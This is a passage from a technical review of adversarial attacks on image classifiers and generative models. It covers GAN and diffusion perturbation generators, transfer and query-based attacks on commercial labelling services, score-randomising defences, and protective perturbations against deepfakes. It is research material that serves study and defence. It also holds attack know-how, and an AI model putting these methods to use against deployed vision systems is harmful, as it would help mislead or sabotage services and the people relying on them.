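| Baluja and Fischer | MNIST | no fixed limit | 1 | 89–96% at the lowest β |
| AdvGAN (Xiao and colleagues) | MNIST | 0.3 of the range | 1 | 98.3% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | ImageNet | 10/255 | 1 | 89.1% |
| AI-GAN (Bai and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 95.4–95.8% |
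| AI-GAN (Bai and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 100 | 87.8% |

The rates can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different classifiers and budgets. Bai and colleagues compare AI-GAN directly with AdvGAN on CIFAR-10, and against a classifier called Wide ResNet they report 95.8 percent for AI-GAN and 94.7 percent for AdvGAN. But Xiao and colleagues had reported 99.3 percent for AdvGAN against the same network, so AI-GAN's higher rate seems to come from a mistake in the table. AI-GAN's real advantage is that it needs only one generator for all the labels.

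### What speed and realism are worth

Xiao and colleagues measured how long three methods took to produce 1,000 adversarial pictures. AdvGAN took less than a hundredth of a second, the fast gradient sign method 0.06 seconds, and a Carlini-Wagner-type optimisation attack more than three hours, or about 11 seconds per picture. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator, which took hours for Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators. PGD is therefore faster for a single photograph, while a generator saves time for a video stream or for a developer who needs millions of adversarial pictures to train a classifier.

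Generators are faster than optimisation, but their attacks are weaker. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a random target on every ImageNet picture, with the largest change averaging 1.5/255. Against the same type of network, Poursaeed and colleagues allowed more than six times as much change and still missed on about one picture in nine. Optimisation can keep adjusting the changes to a difficult photograph, which a generator can't do because it produces them in a single attempt.

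The main evidence that AdvGAN's pictures look realistic is a test in which Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of pictures, one original and one altered by AdvGAN, and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered picture in 49.4 percent of 500 choices, almost exactly the 50 percent expected from guessing. The altered pictures came from an attack that made Inception v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label on all 100 photographs tried. But the attack's budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and people would struggle to see a change that small whatever method produced it. The test also didn't compare AdvGAN with a version without the discriminator, so it does not show that the discriminator made the pictures more realistic.

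Researchers now also train perturbation generators for data other than photographs. *GENADA* (2026) trains one to fool two-label classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings. During training, a smooth function keeps each change within ε. During the attack, the sign function replaces it, so every value moves by the full ε, as in the fast gradient sign method. Other researchers have used GANs to design eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

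### Pictures with no original

A generator can also produce an entire image from scratch. An attacker trains a conditional GAN to generate images of cats that the classifier labels "dog". There is no original photograph to compare these images with, so the definition doesn't include ε, the limit on the size of the change. Researchers call them unrestricted adversarial examples.

In *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, Tsai (2018) first used a loss that kept rewarding higher confidence in the target label. Generated 1s and 7s with the target "2" grew extra spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s, so the classifier's answer was becoming correct. Tsai then changed the loss to count only pictures that had not yet reached the target. Changing a picture further no longer reduced the loss, and the digits kept their shape.

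With this loss, Tsai's generators succeeded on 64.2 percent of attempts against a digit classifier trained to resist attack, and on 61.9 percent against a similar CIFAR-10 classifier. The best PGD results listed for the same classifiers were 10.4 and 52.9 percent, but PGD was limited in how much it could change each image. Tsai printed samples for readers to judge but had no independent raters label them, and he conceded that some of the CIFAR-10 pictures were unconvincing.

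In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured the conflict between making realistic images and fooling the classifier by comparing the gradients of the ordinary GAN loss and the attack loss at each training step. When they trained a GAN from scratch on both losses, the gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that improved the attack made the image less realistic. The conflict was much weaker when they first trained the GAN normally and then fine-tuned it against the classifier. They also made the attack's reward taper off once the target label scored highest, and used the attack loss only on a random share of training steps.

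The researchers mainly attacked a certified digit classifier. For 94.2 percent of the test digits, a proof guaranteed that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could alter the label. The generated digits still fooled the classifier, because the proof covers only images within that distance of those test digits. Even for ten generated digits that the researchers picked for their resemblance to the training set, the nearest training image was typically 0.84 away by the same measure.

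### Who decides that it is a cat?

A generated picture has no original to supply its correct label, as a slightly altered photograph does, and the GAN may not draw what the attacker requested. Dunn and colleagues therefore took pictures that the classifier had given the target label and asked paid online workers which digit they saw. On average, the workers' answers matched the requested digit 80 percent of the time. For pictures from the same GAN without fine-tuning that happened to fool the classifier, the answers matched 66 percent of the time in the untargeted test and 58 percent in the targeted one.

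The 80 percent covers only pictures that the classifier had already given the target label. If a classifier labels a tenth of a generator's cat pictures "dog" and people see a cat in 80 percent of those, the attack has succeeded on 8 percent of the generator's output. In the remaining 20 percent of Dunn and colleagues' pictures, people saw a digit other than the intended one. If they saw the target digit, the classifier was right and the attack had failed.

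A picture should count as a misclassified cat only if people who do not know the requested label say it is a cat. If half of them see a cat and half a dog, the picture is ambiguous, and "dog" is a defensible answer. An average match of 80 percent does not show how many pictures were ambiguous, since it could mean that everyone recognised four pictures in five or that people disagreed about every picture. The generated digits were also not fully convincing as handwriting. Workers asked to choose the more realistic of a generated and a real digit picked the generated one 24 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for perfect imitations.

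Dunn and colleagues repeated the attack on ImageNet with BigGAN, then the leading image GAN, using targets such as "tabby cat" and "slug". After about 100 training steps, the classifier gave more than 10 percent of the pictures the target label. A standard automatic score of image quality typically fell from 70 to about 12, and the paid workers judged only digits, so it is unknown how many of these pictures people would have recognised as the class BigGAN was meant to draw.

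Researchers still fine-tune GANs. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) uses a method called AT-GAN, which makes two copies of a trained generator. One copy stays frozen as a reference for normal output, and the other learns to produce examples that fool the classifier.

*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) reports 92.9 percent targeted success on digits. But the classifier it fools is the GAN's own discriminator, whose training loss rewards it for giving generated pictures the target label. Both networks are trained toward the same result, so the figure is little evidence of how well the attack would work on a fixed classifier that somebody else has trained.

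### Faces labelled "airplane"

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, left both the GAN and the classifier unchanged. They used versions of StyleGAN, a widely used image GAN, trained on human or cartoon faces, and searched for a latent vector z for which the classifier would give the generated image G(z) the target label. With full access to the classifier, they backpropagated through the generator to adjust z for up to 5,000 steps. Without full access, they tried changes to z and observed the classifier's scores, using up to 25,000 queries.

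The classifiers assigned either the ten CIFAR-10 labels or labels for 43 kinds of traffic sign. With full access to the classifier, the average success rate was 97 to 100 percent, so a generated face could be classified as "airplane" or as almost any chosen sign. With only the ability to query the classifier, the average was 62 to 97 percent. Each average comes from ten attempts per label, using images of 32 by 32 pixels.

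None of these classifiers has a label for faces, so any label they give a face is wrong, and Hu and Pang count any such picture as a successful untargeted attack. The experiment shows that an attacker can choose which wrong label the classifier gives. It does not show that an attacker can replace a correct label with a wrong one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, because no correct label was available.

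Ideally, a classifier would refuse to label a face, so Hu and Pang also tested three detectors meant to reject unfamiliar pictures. To succeed, an attack had to pass the detector and still get the target label. With full access, average success ranged from 13 to 96 percent, depending on the detector, the classifier and the GAN. With only queries, the strongest detector kept average success below 3 percent on traffic signs, but success on CIFAR-10 was still 11 to 34 percent.

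The GAN made little difference when the attacker had full access. PGD, starting from real face photographs and limited to changes of 8/255, reached 100 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.3 percent on traffic signs. When the attacker could only query the classifier, the GAN search reached 91.9 percent on traffic signs, while the best of four rival methods reached 25.3 percent on the same kind of faces. The rival methods had to stay within 8/255, while the GAN search could choose any face. On CIFAR-10, two of the rival methods did better than the GAN search, reaching 97.8 and 91.1 percent compared with its 90.0 percent.

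In 2025, Hu and Pang were still attacking network designs from 2016 and 2017. Work on larger pictures has meanwhile moved towards diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses one to generate natural-looking pictures meant to get a chosen wrong label. The baselines for natural-looking examples in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) are all diffusion-based. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) starts from a concept instead of a single photograph, and reports higher targeted success because the attacker can use any picture that still shows the concept.

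It is still unclear whether people agree with the intended labels of images from the new generators. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted examples on people, found that many papers in this field do not evaluate image quality and others use only automatic measures.

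## Attacks on classifiers the attacker cannot inspect

Companies that label images over the internet do not release their classifiers' parameters, so an attacker has two options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on their own surrogate model and tries it on the unseen classifier. In a query attack, they send the classifier many slightly different pictures and estimate from its answers which changes make the chosen label more likely. AdvGAN's dynamic version combines the two by training its surrogate on the unseen classifier's answers.

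### Why a chosen label transfers badly

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how an attack can weaken when it is transferred from a surrogate to an unseen classifier. Its 3,072 weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, and "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 and "fox" by 0.2. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the unseen classifier's for 60 percent of the pixel values and the opposite sign for the rest. The attacker changes every value by 16/255 in the direction that works on the surrogate, which moves the surrogate's score by 1.93. On the unseen classifier, 60 percent of the changes help and 40 percent hurt, so only a fifth of the effect remains, about 0.39. The attack therefore succeeds if the target is "fox", which trails by 0.2, but fails if it is "dog", which trails by 0.5.

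Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, attribute poor transfer to overfitting, because an attack that optimises one picture against one surrogate fits that network's boundaries between labels. They report that a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, produced the chosen label for 99.9 percent of pictures on the surrogate, Inception-v3, but for at most 1 percent on any of six other networks.

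In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested targeted perturbations on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They judged that it had labelled all 100 of their original photographs correctly. When they computed the perturbations on one network, VGG-16, the service gave 57 percent of the pictures a label unrelated to the content. Computing them on several networks raised this to 76 percent, but only 18 percent of the pictures altered this way received a label close to the chosen one. Clarifai used its own list of labels, so an exact match was often impossible and the researchers had to decide what counted as close.

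The gap remained in February 2026, when *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared transfer attacks under a common budget of 16/255. An attack using a plain ensemble of convolutional networks fooled four unseen transformers on 32 to 68 percent of pictures when any error counted. It produced a chosen label on fewer than 1 percent, even when allowed 300 steps instead of 10.

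### Ensembles, transformations and logit losses

An ensemble attack looks for one picture that several surrogates all label "dog". The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives Liu and colleagues' objective, which in the notation used here is

minimise −log( α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ ) + λ ‖x′ − x‖

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the target label for the altered picture x′, the weights αᵢ add up to one, and λ sets the penalty for changing the picture.

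In the linear example, suppose the attacker has three surrogates that each agree with the unseen classifier on 60 percent of the signs, and their disagreements are unrelated. If the attacker follows the majority at each pixel value, he picks the right direction 64.8 percent of the time. The score then moves by 0.57 instead of 0.39, and "dog" overtakes "cat", as long as the same change does not raise "fox" more. Surrogates that all make the same mistakes would be no better than one.

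Later attacks average the networks' logits or losses instead of their probabilities. If three surrogates give "dog" probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.02, the average probability is 0.63, which gives a loss of 0.46. The average of the three separate losses is 1.35, because the third network's loss is 3.9. Averaging losses therefore gives more weight to the network that does not yet predict "dog".

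Attackers can also get some of this variety from a single surrogate by transforming the picture. At each step they randomly resize, crop or distort the picture, calculate the gradient on the transformed copy and use it to update the original. A pattern that raises the "dog" score only at one exact position or scale then no longer helps. The Everywhere method feeds many local regions of the picture to the surrogate to spread evidence for the target across the whole image. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Everywhere used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and forced the chosen label on 23 to 73 percent of pictures, depending on which of seven unseen classifiers without defences it was tested on. L2T, a transformation method from the literature on untargeted attacks, reached 41.5 to 93.6 percent on the same seven.

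The choice of loss matters because a picture that only just fools the surrogate may fail on another network. With the usual loss, −log of the target's probability, the slope with respect to the dog logit is one minus that probability. It is 0.5 when the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, and only 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The loss therefore does little to raise the dog logit further once the surrogate gives "dog" a high probability, even though another network may still label the picture "cat". Maximising the dog logit directly keeps the slope at one. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues list success rates of 3.7 to 12.8 percent on six unseen networks for an attack with this loss, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 percent for the momentum attack. The logit attack was designed to run for hundreds of steps, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

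### Generators that take in the target's name

A trained generator has to find changes that work on many photographs, so it cannot overfit to one of them. AI-GAN already let an attacker choose the target by giving the generator a label. Fang and colleagues' generator, CGNC, receives a description of the target instead, through CLIP. To perturb a cat photograph so that a classifier labels it "dog", CGNC works as follows:

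1. CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase "a photo of a dog" into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. A small network compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and the generator combines these with the photograph's visual features at several stages.
3. The generator's decoder builds the perturbation. Through cross-attention layers, it also draws on the full text vector.
4. A final function, ε · tanh, keeps every pixel change within the budget.

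During training, CGNC draws photographs and target names at random and uses the surrogate's loss for the target label to update the generator. It has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN, although its generator does the same job as AdvGAN's.

A label number contains no information about what a sea lion looks like, whereas CLIP's vector reflects how people use the words in captions. CGNC's perturbations for "sea lion" contain patterns that resemble the animal. When Fang and colleagues removed cross-attention, the success rate on four unseen networks fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Then replacing the text vector with a plain label code lowered it by at most another 3 points. The text therefore seems to help mainly when the decoder has direct access to it.

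*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced the generator with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image model. The method first moves the photograph a quarter of the way towards noise in six small steps. A fine-tuned copy of the model then brings it back, and its training rewards changes at each step that make the surrogate output the target label. The result keeps the photograph's layout and colours but looks more like the target class. Finally, the method clips every pixel value to within 16/255 of the original, which leaves only a faint version of those changes. The process is deterministic, and variants that added random noise averaged 15 to 46 percent success on unseen networks, compared with 71 percent without it.

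Both papers use the same test. The researchers train on ImageNet photographs with either Inception-v3 or ResNet-152 as the surrogate. They then perturb 1,000 other photographs towards each of eight target classes, with a budget of 16/255, and average the success rates across the eight classes.

| Classifier attacked | CGNC, trained on Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow, trained on Inception-v3 | CGNC, trained on ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow, trained on ResNet-152 |
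|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.0% (surrogate) | 90.1% (surrogate) | 53.4% | 69.6% |
| Inception-v4 | 59.4% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.1% | 66.8% | 34.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 42.5% | 77.1% | 95.9% (surrogate) | 92.4% (surrogate) |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.0% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 51.3% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 73.7% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 67.1% | 63.4% | 67.6% |
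| Average of the six unseen networks | 52.8% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 70.8% |

Dual-Flow is weaker than CGNC on the surrogates but stronger on nearly every unseen network, so success on the surrogate poorly predicts transfer. The perturbation budget is about ten times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to force a random label on ImageNet with full access to the model. A generator succeeds less often as it has to handle more target labels. Fang and colleagues propose covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels with five generators, each handling 200.

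### Unequal comparisons

The two papers report different success rates for C-GSP, an earlier generator that both use as a baseline. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues report 46.6 percent on Inception-v4 and 36.7 percent on Inception-ResNet-v2, while Chen and colleagues report 66.9 and 66.6 percent. CGNC's average lead over C-GSP is 10 percentage points with Fang and colleagues' numbers and less than 2 with Chen and colleagues'.

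Wang and colleagues found that such problems are common. When they ran attacks under the same conditions, some newer methods did worse than established ones. Of seven later ensemble methods for untargeted attacks, only two had a higher average than the plain ensemble. They warn against comparing methods of different types, since attackers could often combine them, and against ignoring how much computation each attack needs, since many recent attacks calculate several gradients per step. They also recommend saving each picture as a PNG or JPG before testing it, because some researchers test pictures with fractional pixel values.

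Their results also weaken the case for generators. Fang and colleagues compared CGNC with attacks that optimise each picture separately, and the best of these reached at most 16 percent on any unseen network. L2T also optimises each picture separately, but in the benchmark it reached 79 percent on Inception-v3 and 81 percent on VGG-16, both higher than the rates of CGNC and Dual-Flow trained on ResNet-152. The surrogates and targets were different, so these rates are not directly comparable, but the generators' large lead in their own papers is partly due to comparison with weak attacks.

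*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack, LTA, with average success rates of 90 to 98 percent. These are not directly comparable with the much lower rates above, because any wrong label counts as a success and the averages include the surrogate. LTA encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's image compressor, then adjusts the compressed version over 150 steps so that the decoded picture raises the surrogate's loss for the correct label. At each step it tests four randomly resized and cropped copies. The decoder tends to produce smooth changes rather than fine noise, which Shaar and colleagues believe is why the attack transfers well between different types of network. From ResNet-50 to the transformer ViT-B/16, it succeeded on 71.3 percent of pictures, compared with 49.5 percent for the best competing attack.

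LTA has a nominal budget of 16/255, but it penalises larger changes rather than forbidding them. Shaar and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels for the altered pictures, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per value. A picture within the budget cannot fall below 24.05 decibels, so the attack must often exceed it. Eight people who judged pictures one at a time thought 19 percent of LTA's pictures were unmodified photographs, compared with 91.5 percent of the clean ones.

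### Estimating a direction from the answers

If a classifier returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without a surrogate. Suppose the cat logit leads the dog logit by 1.90, and adding a random pattern u, scaled by 0.01, to the image reduces the lead to 1.88. The slope along u is (1.88 − 1.90) / 0.01 = −2, so moving along u helps "dog". One pattern gives the slope in only one direction, so the attacker repeats this with many patterns, weights each by its slope and averages them to estimate the gradient. He then takes a PGD-style step and starts again. Other score-based attacks skip the estimate and make random changes, keeping each one only if it improves the score.

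*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports query counts for attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 12.75/255. NES, which estimates gradients from 60 patterns per step, succeeded on 99.3 percent of the photographs with an average of 1,406 queries. Square Attack, which tries random square patches, succeeded on all of them with an average of 74. Both attacks only had to cause an error, and the averages exclude failed attempts. Forcing a chosen label generally takes more queries.

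When the service returns only a label, small changes to the cat photograph usually leave that label unchanged, so the attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier already labels "dog" and moves it towards the cat photograph. If a half-and-half blend is still labelled "dog", he moves closer to the cat; if not, he moves back. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. He then uses further queries to find nearby points on the boundary that are closer to the cat, and stops when people would see only a cat. Dashtbani and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks.

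*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could make a commercial product give a chosen label by querying it. The researchers altered a photograph of skiers so that Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, labelled it "dog". This is stronger evidence about chosen labels than the Clarifai test, in which most pictures received a wrong label other than the chosen one. However, the demonstration gives no success rate and concerns the service as it was in 2018.

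### Committing early to one wrong label

An untargeted query attack that only lowers the score for "cat" may waste queries by pushing the picture towards "fox" for a while, then towards "dog", without reaching either. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) let the attack run for a few steps, check which wrong label has the highest score, and aim at that label from then on. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8/255 and at most 10,000 steps. On ResNet-50, it raised the success rate of the SimBA attack from 43 to 70 percent and of a modified Square Attack from 81 to 94 percent. Across five classifiers, the modified Square Attack's average number of queries fell from 1,076 to 759, with each failure counted as the full 10,000.

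The method did not help attacks that already track the strongest wrong label. Square Attack in its normal form, which uses the logit margin, succeeded on 98.7 percent of pictures with or without the method. The method also did not help against two classifiers trained to resist attack, because on almost every photograph the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did.

Committing to a random wrong label worked much worse than committing to none. SimBA's success fell to 14 percent and the modified Square Attack's to 53 percent. The procedure stops at the first wrong label, whichever it is, so the share of pictures that received the random label may have been even lower. The saving therefore comes from accepting a label that the classifier already ranks second or close to it, and an attacker who wants "dog" gets it only on photographs where "dog" already ranks that high.

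### Hiding the scores

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random number m for every query. For example, logits of 5.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1.7 for "fox" give "dog" a probability of 13 percent. The classifier reports 27 percent if m = 0.5 and 2 percent if m = 2. An attacker who sees the "dog" score rise cannot tell whether their change or the random number caused it. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not fall, but users who rely on the confidence scores receive distorted ones.

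With m drawn from 0.5 to 1,000, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 100 to 48.5 percent and NES's from 99.3 to 56.9 percent. An attacker can regain much of the lost success by sending each picture many times and averaging the answers. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack succeeded on 36 to 40 percent of pictures with one query per step and on 72 to 74 percent with 100 queries per step. The defence does not affect label-only attacks, because they do not use the scores.

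Averaging may not be necessary. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the classifier returns the scaled logits, and scaling multiplies every gap between logits by the same m, so the ratio between two gaps stays the same. In the example, "cat" leads "dog" by 1.9 and "fox" by 6.8, a ratio of 0.28. With m = 2 the gaps are 3.8 and 13.6, and the ratio is still 0.28. The ratio reaches zero exactly when "dog" ties with "cat", so an attacker could track it with a single query per picture. Dashtbani and colleagues' own adaptive attack uses averaging instead of this ratio.

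An earlier defence called AAA alters the classifier's scores so that an attacker following them often moves in the wrong direction. A modified version of Square Attack broke this defence by reversing direction after ten steps without progress. The change raised the success rate from 45.8 to 81.4 percent, but it also raised the average number of queries for a successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

### From academic classifiers to a deployed one

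The networks in the eight-target test are all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A deployed classifier may have a different design, training data, list of labels and way of resizing pictures. Design alone can matter a great deal. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained generators on VGG-16 and tried them on 41 other networks. Their best generator changed convolutional networks' labels on 84 percent of pictures but transformers' labels on only 25 percent, with any wrong label counting as a success.

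An attacker who can see the classifier's answers may try several perturbations and keep one that works. If each attempt had an independent 25 percent chance, at least one of ten would succeed 94 percent of the time. Nakka and Alahi reached 45 percent on transformers with ten generators and 54 percent with forty. They tried the strongest generators first, and some photographs probably resist most of them, so repeated attempts help much less than they would if each were independent.

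Low success rates in academic tests are weak evidence that a deployed classifier is safe. The plain ensemble forced a chosen label on less than 1 percent of pictures for four transformers, but L2T did so on 41.5 to 93.6 percent for the same four, using a single surrogate. Academic rates show which attacks are worth trying on an unknown classifier, but they do not give the probability that one will succeed. Measuring that requires attacking the deployed system itself, as researchers have since done with commercial models that describe images.

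## Experiments in which the generative model is the victim

An attacker can check an attack on a classifier by reading the label it outputs. A generative model outputs a picture instead, so a person or a separate classifier has to judge which category the picture shows. For example, an attack on a model that compresses and restores photographs succeeds if the original shows a cat and the restored picture is judged to show a dog.

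### The kitten picture

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked a VAE-GAN. Its encoder turns a picture into a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into a picture. Both parts come from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by comparing each restored picture with the original. The decoder in a VAE-GAN learns from a discriminator instead, and its restored pictures are noticeably better. The discriminator is not used after training.

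Kos and colleagues imagined two people who share a copy of such a model to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent vector, which the receiver decodes. The attacker also has a copy of the model but cannot tamper with the transmission, so he puts an altered kitten picture on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and encodes the picture, but the receiver's decoder outputs a picture that the attacker chose, such as a request to pay money into his bank account. This scenario was only a motivation, and the experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small pictures of faces.

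### Three attacks on one model

Write Enc for the encoder, Dec for the decoder, x for the original picture and x′ for the altered one. All three attacks minimise

λ ‖x′ − x‖₂ + L(x′)

The first term keeps the change small, λ sets its weight, and L differs from attack to attack.

For the classifier attack, the attacker trains a small classifier on the latent vectors of labelled pictures while the VAE-GAN's weights stay fixed. If pₜ is the probability that this classifier gives the target label, then

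L = −log pₜ(Enc(x′))

For the reconstruction attack, the attacker picks a picture xₜ from the target class and compares the two restored pictures:

L = reconstruction loss between Dec(Enc(x′)) and Dec(Enc(xₜ))

The full version also keeps the VAE's usual penalty on unusual latent vectors. The latent attack leaves out the decoder and compares only the vectors:

L = ‖Enc(x′) − Enc(xₜ)‖₂

The latent attack took 236 seconds for 1,000 digits. The reconstruction attack took longer, 734 seconds, because it has to reconstruct the image at every step.

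To count successes automatically, Kos and colleagues reconstructed each altered picture, encoded the reconstruction, and labelled it with the added classifier. The table gives the share of reconstructions that received the target label, averaged over the 90 pairs of original and target digit, and the root-mean-square change to the pixel values.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST change | SVHN success | SVHN change |
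|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added classifier | 22% | 31/255 | no effective setting found | 8/255 |
| Reconstruction loss | 84% | 33/255 | 3% | 11/255 |
| Latent vector | 76% | 27/255 | 51% | 13/255 |

The latent attack's success depends heavily on the choice of target picture. None of the restored digits counted as an 8 when the attack aimed at one particular 8, but success for that target averaged 66 percent when it aimed at the average latent vector of all the training 8s.

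Kos and colleagues also inspected the images by eye. Of 100 house numbers with the target 0, the model restored about 85 as convincing zeros after the latent attack and only about 5 after the reconstruction attack. However, in a sample of twelve altered house numbers, two already looked like zeros before the model restored them, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. A sender would not have seen the original digit clearly in those four, so they are weak examples of an image that clearly shows one digit being restored as another.

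### Why a fooled classifier can leave a poor picture

The classifier attack made the added classifier give the target label for almost every digit, but only 22 percent of the restored digits counted as the target. When the target was 4, none of the restored digits counted as a 4, whatever the original digit was, and most looked like 5s.

Suppose a latent vector has only two numbers. Cat photographs encode to points near (0, 0) and dog photographs to points near (10, 0), and the added classifier outputs "dog" whenever the first number is above 5. An attack on the classifier can succeed by ending at (6, 0), where the decoder may draw a blend of cat and dog, or at (6, 30), far from any training photograph, where it may draw a smudge. The latent attack instead aims at (10, 0), where the decoder has learned to draw dogs.

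Kos and colleagues' explanation is essentially that the added classifier can be confidently wrong about vectors far from the training data, and that the decoder cannot turn those vectors into plausible pictures. Anyone evaluating an attack on a generative model therefore needs to check the output picture, since a label computed from the latent vector can be misleading.

### Altering the vector instead of the picture

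*LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) keeps the sender and receiver but moves the attacker between them. The attacker leaves the photograph unchanged and adds a fixed vector Δz to the latent vector on its way to the receiver. The model was a VAE without a discriminator, trained on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces, and the two categories were "smile" and "no smile". Adding Δz was meant to put a smile on a face, and subtracting it was meant to remove one.

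Δz was learned by minimising the classification loss for the opposite label plus the size of Δz. The same vector worked on almost any face, like the universal perturbations of Poursaeed and colleagues. Kos and colleagues, by contrast, had to run a separate optimisation for each picture.

Creswell and colleagues report a classifier's average confidence instead of a success rate. For a VAE trained before the attack, restored smiling faces scored 0.79 as smiles, and unsmiling faces altered by adding Δz scored 0.98. In the other direction, restored unsmiling faces scored 0.85 as unsmiling, and altered smiling faces scored 0.95. The altered faces were thus more typical of their new category than genuine ones, and Creswell and colleagues point out that this could reveal the attack.

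An ordinary digital signature on the latent vector would expose this kind of tampering, but it would not stop the attack by Kos and colleagues, because in that attack the sender encodes the altered picture and would sign the result.

### Perturbations that protect photographs

Since then, much of the work on attacking image-producing models has had a protective purpose. Image-translation GANs take in a photograph and output an edited version. StarGAN, for example, changes attributes of a face such as hairstyle or age, while SimSwap transfers one person's face onto another person's picture. Someone who fears such deepfakes can perturb a photograph before posting it, so that the edit fails. For an editing model G, the perturbation δ should

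maximise the difference between G(x) and G(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is an untargeted attack, because any spoiled output will do.

Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark that runs seven such protections against eight deepfake generators, five of them without diffusion and three with it. One protection is the latent attack of Kos and colleagues. To measure whether the edited face still shows the same person, the benchmark uses a face-recognition distance d and calculates

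1 − d(x, G(x)) / d(x, G(x′))

If an ordinary edit moves the face 0.3 away from the original and an edit of the protected photograph moves it 0.6 away, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means the protection added no distortion beyond what the generator causes anyway.

On this measure, the nine-year-old latent attack beat the other six on five of the eight generators, scoring 0.61 on SimSwap and 0.69 on DiffFace, a diffusion model. It scored only 0.01 on DiffAE, another diffusion model. Plain PGD, which directly maximises the difference between outputs, scored 0.44 on SimSwap but 0.04 on DiffFace. Baek and colleagues traced this weakness to the repeated removal of noise. When they raised the number of denoising steps in DiffAE from 10 to 200, PGD's effect on the output's pixels fell by more than four-fifths.

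In these results, the mechanism of Kos and colleagues also works on much more capable generators. The results do not establish that an attacker can choose the output, because the benchmark counts any disruption as a success.

A person posting a photograph usually cannot know which generator someone will use on it. Baek and colleagues therefore took the effect of a perturbation made for a different generator and divided it by the effect of one made for the generator in use. For the five protections that need access to a generator, the average ratio ranged from 29 to 69 percent. These averages overstate how well the protections work on other generators, because one of the measures used rates the output's visual quality and is well above zero even when a perturbation does nothing.

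The drop is clearer in the identity score. A latent-attack perturbation made for BlendFace, a face-swapping model, scored 0.54 on it, but one made for SimSwap scored about 0.005. Optimising against SimSwap and DiffAE together raised this to 0.010, which is still almost no protection. The benchmark reports identical scores for its two multi-generator methods on three of the four unseen generators. This looks like a copying mistake, so it is uncertain how much using several generators helps in general.

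Image processing may undo even a perturbation that works against the generator. JPEG compression and blurring weakened PGD's protection sharply, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that passing a picture through a diffusion model can neutralise perturbations, including protective ones.

### Discriminators that also classify

Some GANs contain a classifier. The discriminator of an AC-GAN, like that of AI-GAN, has a second output that predicts the image's class, so it can mislabel a cat photograph as "dog", as any classifier can. The generator is given a class and trained to produce images that the discriminator assigns to that class.

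That reward creates an opening for an attack from inside the GAN. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, suggested that a generator could raise the "dog" score with an adversarial pattern instead of drawing a better dog. They made a similar argument about the real-or-generated output. Suppose this output changes by at most L_D for each unit of change in the picture, and the picture by at most L_G for each unit of change in the generator's weights. To raise the output from 0 to 1, the weights must then move by at least

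1 / (L_D × L_G)

If the discriminator is very sensitive, L_D is large and a tiny adjustment may be enough for the generator to fool it without improving much, which would slow training.

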